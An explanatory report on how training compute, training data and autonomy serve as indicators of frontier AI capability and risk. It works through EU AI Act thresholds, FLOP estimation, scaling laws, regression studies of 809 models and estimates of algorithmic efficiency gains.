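# Training compute, training data and autonomy as indicators of what frontier AI models can do

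## What are these three indicators, and what would make one reliable?

Governments, AI companies and forecasters use training compute, training data and autonomy to judge how capable an AI model is and how much harm it could do. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from, and people describe it by its size and, less exactly, by its quality. Autonomy is the model's ability to complete long tasks without human help. Each is an indicator, or proxy, that people measure because they cannot directly measure everything a model can do. In particular, they want to know whether it has dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack or helping to make a biological weapon.

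Testing a model is the obvious alternative to using indicators, but it can't be done until the model exists, and by then the developer has spent the money and wants to release it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue for early indicators because some harms from AI may be severe or irreversible once a model is in use. They also expect each assessment to take substantial expertise and resources, both of which are limited among regulators. Tests can also miss capabilities because a tester tries only some of the tasks for which people will later use the model. The European Union acknowledged this in its 2024 AI Act. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, says that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market.

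### Three criteria in one law

The same law uses all three indicators to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the European Commission says includes risks to safety and fundamental rights and the loss of control over a model. Developers of these models have extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111 gives as examples the quality or size of the training data set, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and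 output the model handles, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, also lists training compute and the number of parameters among the criteria.

Compute alone can trigger the presumption, while data and autonomy count only as part of an overall assessment. Still, the recital describes compute only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", based on the state of the art when the law took effect.

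"Level of autonomy" is also ambiguous. It could mean what a model can do unaided, or how much freedom its operator gives it, which is better called permitted autonomy. An operator may require a person's approval for every step a very able model takes, or let a weak one run all night unsupervised.

### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large quantities. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip.) A language model consists of a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the main phase of training, the model predicts the next token in a text, a token being roughly a short word or part of a word, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A short formula gives the approximate amount of arithmetic:

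C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of two steps. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value passing through the network and adds the product to a running sum, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

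Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example, because Meta disclosed both quantities. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, give 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the team's own figure. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. When Erben and colleagues included it, they got 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and the difference would be larger for a model trained mostly on very long passages.

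Counting N takes more care in a mixture-of-experts model. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, in which every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, the "experts", and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so including them would count operations that no chip performed. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the active parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does the same. The choice can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with active parameters, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but 3.6 × 10²⁵ with all parameters, which is above it. The European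 Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define N as the total number of parameters, but offer the formula only for dense models, where the two counts are the same.

Since D is part of the formula, data set size and training compute are not independent pieces of evidence. A small model can also use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on more data. In *UberWeb*'s comparison, Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, comes to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, against 2.7 × 10²³ for a Granite model with 3 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Data quality does not affect C, because a token of spam takes as much arithmetic as a token of a physics textbook. Yet the Llama Team attribute their model's gains over its predecessors mainly to better and more diverse data and larger scale.

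### Benchmarks and capability indices

Testing whether any of these figures predicts capability requires a measure of capability to compare them with. The usual one is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a certain range of ability. If it is too hard, they all score close to zero (or 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, because of guessing). If it is too easy, they all score close to 100%, and researchers call it saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years of their introduction and some within months, so no single benchmark can be used to track progress for long.

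A capability index combines many benchmarks on a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method of Ho and colleagues. Every model receives a number for its capability, and every benchmark receives one for its difficulty and another for its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability does:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

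Here σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A fitting program sets the difficulties by searching for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because different models took some of the same tests. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, the program can use B's scores to compare A with C.

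The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between models are meaningful. Ho and colleagues fixed WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, at 2.65. The formula converts those values to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. An improvement that took OpenAI more than two years therefore adds only ten percentage points on an easy test, a distortion that the index corrects. The published version, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's overview, uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

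The fitting program receives no information about compute or release dates, so if compute correlates with the index, the method did not build that result in. The index's weakness is that it reduces a model's capability to a single number. The justification, given in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, and they found exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a software-engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The problem is clearer when people are put on the same scale, because no single ordering fits both people and models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an essay that extends the method, points out that most people solve abstract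 puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on very hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. This is the most problematic limitation for a study of risk, because a dangerous capability may well be narrow.

### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do when a competent person gives it a task and suitable tools. Even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to measure risk, because the amount of harm also depends on the model's propensities (what it tends to do without being told, such as exceeding its instructions), its safeguards, who has access to it, and its reach (how many people and businesses use it).

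Suppose a developer trains a model that is good at finding flaws in banking software. The developer might offer it to a dozen vetted security firms through a service that it monitors and can switch off, or it might publish the parameters for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. The risk is far greater in the second case, although the training compute, the training data and the model's autonomy are the same in both. Reach can also create risks of its own. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, gives the example of biases in a model, which become a systemic problem when the model is widely used.

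The risk from a given capability can also change over time. Erben and colleagues point out that a worrying capability may become less worrying as defenders adopt AI and society adapts, and they say the relationship between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood. The EU's presumption therefore rests on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Evidence that larger training runs yield better benchmark scores supports only the first.

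### Five tests of an indicator

Erben and colleagues want an indicator to track capability, be measurable before release, be open to outside checks and resist circumvention. Recital 111 adds that the compute threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. These requirements lead to five questions to ask about each of compute, data and autonomy.

1. Does the indicator rank models correctly? A model with a higher value should usually be the more capable one, including among close rivals at the frontier, the group of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Some failures are easy to spot. One of the examples in the European Commission's guidelines is a chess-playing model with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. That is ten times the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, but a model that can only play chess is not one. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect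 proxy for generality and capabilities" and, for now, the most suitable basis for that criterion.

2. Does a fixed value keep its meaning over time? Laws and company policies have to write down a number. If developers learn to get more capability from the same compute, a line that once caught only the most advanced models will later miss new ones that are just as capable. An indicator can rank this month's models well and still fail here.

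3. Is the figure available before the capability exists? Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, the long first pass over the data, that a model will exceed a compute threshold. They add that a notice at that stage may be of limited use for assessing risk, because there is no trained model to examine.

4. Can outsiders measure it? An outsider can estimate compute without seeing the model's design, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In a set of 23 estimates, this method and the parameter formula differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an error of 30%. Developers may treat the size of the data set as a trade secret, and measuring autonomy requires access to the model itself.

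5. Does the indicator hold up when developers have reason to game it? Erben and colleagues argue that under current methods a developer who cuts compute to stay below a line also gives up capability. They warn as well that any definition of what counts as training compute rewards techniques that fall outside it. Benchmark scores have a similar weakness, since developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests.

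The answers are likely to differ because the indicators apply to different stages of a model's development. Compute and data are inputs that the developer mostly decides on in advance, and any conclusion about capability drawn from them is an extrapolation from earlier models. They are not entirely settled in advance because developers continue with post-training, all the training that follows the first pass over the data. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning. Autonomy is an output that testers observe in a finished or nearly finished model, usually as a time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a stated probability. It is a much more direct measure of what the model can do, but it is available later and depends on the tasks and tools the testers chose.

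## Does more training compute mean a more capable model?

On average, models trained with more compute are more capable. Across models of very different sizes, they usually score higher on tests, and the relation is regular enough for researchers to write it as a formula. The relation is much less regular between models of similar size. It is hard to check among the newest and most capable models because most of their developers keep the training figures secret.

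### The scaling law for loss

The most regular relation is between compute and loss, the quantity that training reduces. When a model predicts the next token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, 50% gives 0.69 and 100% gives 0. Some loss is unavoidable because several continuations of a sentence may be equally reasonable, and the rest is called the reducible loss.

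A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its compute, size or data. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it. In their formula the loss has three parts: a floor, a part that shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and a part that shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. A developer who only enlarges the model soon gains little, because the part that depends on data stays the same. If the developer increases both in the right proportion, the reducible loss follows a power law in compute, which Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write as

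L = A × C⁻ᵅ

L is the reducible loss, A and α are fitted constants, with α between 0 and 1, and C is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor divides the loss by the same factor, whatever the starting amount of compute. With the Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute, according to Fogelson and colleagues. A tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

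More training compute reliably lowers a model's loss, but the loss gives little information about what the model can do. For example, nobody can tell from a small drop in loss whether a model has learned to write a working program.

### Why the curve changes with the measure

Fogelson and colleagues explain how a smooth fall in loss can produce quite different curves on other measures. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of T tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If the loss is L, the model gets each token right with a probability of about e⁻ᴸ. If the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−L × T), so the answer length it gets right half the time is about 0.69/L tokens. The table applies these formulas to invented loss values, each half the one before.

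| Reducible loss per token | Correct answers (100 tokens) | Wrong answers | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2% | 98% | 17 tokens |
| 0.02 | 14% | 86% | 35 tokens |
| 0.01 | 37% | 63% | 69 tokens |
| 0.005 | 61% | 39% | 139 tokens |
| 0.0025 | 78% | 22% | 277 tokens |
| 0.00125 | 88% | 12% | 555 tokens |
| 0.000625 | 94% | 6% | 1,109 tokens |

Each row represents the same proportional improvement in loss, and so the same multiple of compute. The benchmark score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this shape in real scores. Towards the bottom of the table, the share of wrong answers roughly halves with each row. There, log(1/error) rises linearly with log compute, so each further tenfold reduction in errors takes about the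 same multiple of compute. The capability index of Ho and colleagues is also roughly linear in log compute.

The last column doubles from row to row, which makes it a power law in compute. Fogelson and colleagues apply this argument to time horizons, replacing tokens with the steps of a task. If the chance of error at each step halves, the model can complete a task about twice as long at the same success rate. They cite an analysis that found a power law between compute and time horizons, though some of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. The derivation is also idealised, because real steps are not independent and a model can often notice and correct a mistake.

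This matters when people ask whether a lead in compute produces a lasting lead in capability. A developer who was always two rows ahead of a rival in the table would see its benchmark lead shrink from 35 percentage points (37% against 2%) to 16 (94% against 78%). In the last column, its lead would grow from 52 tokens to 832.

Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider any measure P that varies smoothly with compute and never falls as compute grows. Two developers start from the same compute C₀, and one multiplies it by b each year while the other multiplies it by a smaller factor a. If P has an upper limit, then

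P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows.

The gap closes even though the first developer's lead in compute keeps widening, because both scores approach the same ceiling. If P has no upper limit and its growth is regular enough, the gap closes only when P grows more slowly than log log C. Going from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP raises ln ln C by just 0.69. The two developers' error rates and benchmark scores therefore converge in the long run, while their time horizons and log(1/error) do not.

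Both descriptions can be true of the same skill, as in chess. Engines may keep getting stronger with more compute, but a cheap phone already beats the world champion, so the extra strength makes no difference against human opponents. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous capabilities have a similar ceiling. If most of the harm comes from being able to reproduce a software flaw reliably, developers with a fixed budget will eventually gain that ability too. The number of targets an attacker can hit, however, has no such ceiling.

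The theorem describes the long run, and the gap can widen for years before it closes. The theorem also assumes that all developers share the same improvements in efficiency. Researchers have to compare models from many developers to find out how well actual models can be ranked by capability using their training compute.

### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the largest such comparison. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they computed training compute as 6ND and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, corrected for guessing. They then fitted this regression:

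ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀C + period + developer + residual

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score y, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The period term measures progress that all developers shared between three successive periods. The developer term measures whether a company's models do consistently better than expected from their compute and date, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The residual is the part of an individual model's result that the other terms don't explain.

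A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e⁰·⁷⁹, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and ten times the compute raises them to 2.2 to 1, a score of about 69%. The same increase takes a model from 10% to about 20%, or from 90% to about 95%.

Dividing any other term by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Microsoft's developer term is 1.41, and 1.41/0.79 is about 1.78, so Microsoft's models performed as if they had 10¹·⁷⁸, or about 60, times the compute of models from small developers. For DeepSeek the factor is 2.3. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are less reliable. Their standard errors are nearly as large as the effects, so the data hardly show whether those companies had an advantage.

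The variation that compute, period and developer don't explain is a bigger problem for ranking models by compute. Among the ten main developers, after controlling for those three factors, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Two models that the same company trained with the same compute in the same period could score about 35% and 65%. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems, the efficiency ratio was 186.

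Mertens and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. They used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages the improvement in fit from each. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, company effects explained 14% to 18%, and shared progress explained very little. About 47% remained unexplained. Among only the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45%.

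The data somewhat understate how much compute matters. Many of the 809 models are variants made by further training an existing model, and 770 of the leaderboard entries trace back to 211 base models. Where Mertens and colleagues had no separate token count for a variant, they used its base model's. Variants of the same base therefore have almost the same recorded compute, so compute cannot explain the differences between their scores. In a study of 211 separate training runs, compute's share might well be above 32%.

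The slope is also steeper for models trained with less compute. Among major developers' models with below-median compute, a tenfold increase adds 1.10 to the log-odds. Among those above the median, it adds 0.47, which would raise a 50% score to only about 61%. Diminishing returns are one possible reason. Another is that the compute figures for large closed models are estimates, and random errors in an explanatory variable flatten a regression slope. Either way, compute is a weaker guide to differences in score among large models than among small ones.

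### Why 32% and 80–90% can both be true

The study's most quoted result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues took the best model from the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, GPT-4.5. For each model, they added up the terms of the regression and calculated the share that came from compute, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of one model's fitted score, whereas the 32% is a share of the differences among 809 models.

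Compute can account for most of the improvement from an early frontier model to a much larger later one, yet be a poor guide to which of two similar models is better. Similarly, age accounts for nearly all the difference in height between a toddler and an adult, but for very little of the difference among adults. The percentage of a model's score attributed to each term also depends on that term's baseline. The developer term, for example, is measured relative to small developers, and a different reference group would change the percentages.

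Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developers and −1.3 to the models themselves. On these figures, compute accounts for more than the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 scored unusually low given its compute, its developer and the shared progress.

### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

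That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues say that the compute of the top models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. Their appendix gives 10²³·⁹ FLOP for Llama 2 70B, which agrees with Meta's published figures, and 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷) for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-sixtieth as much.

OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as the product of scaling up compute and data, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company would not say how large the model was. Mertens and colleagues took their figures for large closed models from LifeArchitect, a website where the analyst Alan D. Thompson (unrelated to their study) publishes estimates of parameters and training tokens. Thompson (2026) says he bases his estimates on prices, chip supply, comparisons with open models, private information from developers, and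 jumps in benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. He says that when he estimates 2 trillion parameters, the real number is roughly between 1 and 3 trillion. He derives his first estimate of the tokens from the parameters, so an error in the parameter count can carry over into the token count. The formula for training compute, 6ND, multiplies the two, which can compound the error. The study may also be partly circular, because it uses these estimates to explain MMLU-Pro scores, and Thompson uses MMLU-Pro scores to help make them.

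The hardware provides a more independent check on the study's figure. In a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Some developers use 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the total to 2.8 × 10²⁷, still below the study's figure. No large run keeps its chips at full speed. Josh You of Epoch AI likewise says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, the hardware estimates imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

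The study's figure is therefore almost certainly too high, and Epoch AI's benchmark-based figure is probably too low. The next table shows how much of the 2.5 gain in log-odds would be due to compute under each estimate, using the slope for all 809 models and the lower slope for large ones. It holds everything else in the regression fixed, so it is only a rough guide.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | FLOP | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Gain from compute, slope 0.79 | Gain from compute, slope 0.47 |
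|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000-fold | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Hardware, high | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 700-fold | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Hardware, low | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 150-fold | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, from benchmarks | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 80-fold | 1.5 | 0.9 |

With the main slope, compute accounts for 60% to 90% of the gain under the three lower estimates. It is still the largest single factor but no longer explains the whole gain, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. With the slope for large models, compute accounts for about a third to a half of the gain.

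Because the estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and compute was still the main source of growth, at +1.5. But this check overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute. It uses 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what 6ND gives for 14.8 trillion tokens and all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and compute's contribution falls from 1.5 to about 0.5. The two models' scores imply a total gain of 1.8. (The paper's table gives 2.5, the total from the main analysis, and its components add up to 1.2.) Counting inactive parameters would also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which may be one reason for its low factor of 2.3.

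The study gives good evidence that compute predicts scores across a wide range of sizes. Its claim about the frontier is much weaker, because it relies on a comparison of two models and the figure for one of them is doubtful. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which use extra computation on each answer, because they had no data on that computation. When they included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

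### Inferring compute from test scores

Epoch AI's low figure for GPT-4.5 comes from a procedure that affects much of the evidence about frontier models. When a developer discloses too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which a model of average efficiency would match the new model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To allow for recent gains in efficiency, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

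The method was tested by leaving out models with known training compute one at a time and estimating the compute of each. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, whose true figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, and 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, whose true figure is 1.0 × 10²⁴.

These estimates are reasonable for some purposes, such as guessing whether a model is likely to have crossed a legal threshold. They cannot show that compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does. DeepSeek-V2, for example, did much better on tests than its compute would suggest. If DeepSeek had kept its compute secret, the method would have estimated nearly five times the true figure, and the data would not have shown this counterexample. The method probably underestimates the compute used for GPT-4.5,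 since hardware estimates are two to nine times higher than the figure its scores imply. Both errors move the model towards the curve, so a chart that includes such estimates shows a tighter relation between compute and capability than really exists.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, compiled in 2025, has 33 entries, but only nine have compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as high-precision. Seven estimates rest mainly on benchmark scores, including those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another eight models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the relation between the two may be different for them. A further 22 models may belong on the list.

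An average error of 2.2-fold matters much more when comparing close rivals than when one model used a thousand times the compute of another. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute. The differences an indicator would have to detect were therefore about as large as the error in the estimates.

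The same article gives two cases in which ranking frontier models by training compute gave the wrong order. Meta planned to train Llama 4 Behemoth on more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet it did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to improved post-training. Its comparison covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. The exact figures are uncertain here too, but the names OpenAI gave the models were a better guide to their relative ability than training compute was.

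### What is known about the models of 2026

Outsiders mostly have to estimate the training compute of the leading closed models from limits on computing capacity and indirect clues. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre in December 2025 could perform more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the site could perform over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, or about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a three-month run that used the entire site. Lee expected the capacity of the largest site to more than double by the end of 2026. A real run would probably use much less compute than this, because developers also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Josh You told Transformer that it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to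 use half its chips for three months on a single run.

Forecasts of how many models have passed a given level of training compute are also extrapolations. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and if the trend continued there would be about 30 by the start of 2027. Spending is better documented, but the figures are not broken down by model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but nobody can work out the size of a single training run from that total.

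A newer method estimates the number of parameters from how many obscure facts a model can recall. Thompson reports that Bojie Li of Pine AI calibrated it on 89 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The method estimates about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, and about 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Even with an exact parameter count, we could not calculate the training compute, because we would still not know the number of training tokens.

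DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out 14 months after Grok-3 and did better on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with roughly a fiftieth of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and rates that estimate as high-precision. Training compute is easier to assess for open-weight models. Thompson lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before any extra computation in post-training. His figures for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released the same month, give 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He lists GPQA scores of 84.6% for Grok-3, 90.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 90.5% for Kimi K2.6.

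## How quickly do efficiency gains change what a given amount of compute buys?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscored Grok-3 with about a fiftieth of the training compute because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. A fiftyfold reduction in 14 months is equivalent to almost 30-fold a year, but two models and one test aren't enough to establish a general rate. Published estimates range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

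### Two ways to measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and should match a run of that size that used the old methods. Almost nobody trains a huge model with outdated methods, so researchers have to infer the gain.

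One way is to fit a scaling law that includes time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They started from the Chinchilla law and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

E is the unavoidable loss, Y is the year of the model and Y₀ is the reference year. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. "Algorithmic progress in language models" used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a given amount of compute becomes about 2.7 times as effective each year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

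The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any one time, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the study's lead author, cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also reports that recalculating the original estimate with newer data gives a much wider interval, 1.5 to 64.

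The other way is to pick a score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and found that the compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold by 2019. This approach needs few assumptions, but the answer depends on the score chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an old method can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have saved little. The old method might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard score, which makes the saving look enormous.

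### Estimates for recent models

Ho and colleagues, in the 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, separated compute from methods with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimates of k come from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, each with four models of different sizes trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

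The estimate rests on twelve models, and the three model families give different results. Llama 2 alone implies a 4-fold gain a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. When k is lower, extra compute helps less, so the equation attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why k is low for Llama 3.1, and they put the overall range at 1- to 50-fold. Their central estimate was higher, at 9-fold, when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

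In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, he drew a line through the models that had each reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. The weighted mean was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

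| Estimate | Method | Models | Fall in compute needed per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law with a time term | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Capability index, with k from Llama models | No distilled models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | The same | The same | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
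| MIRI | Least compute at each score level | 2023–2025, distilled models included | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Anson Ho | Judgement from the published estimates | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

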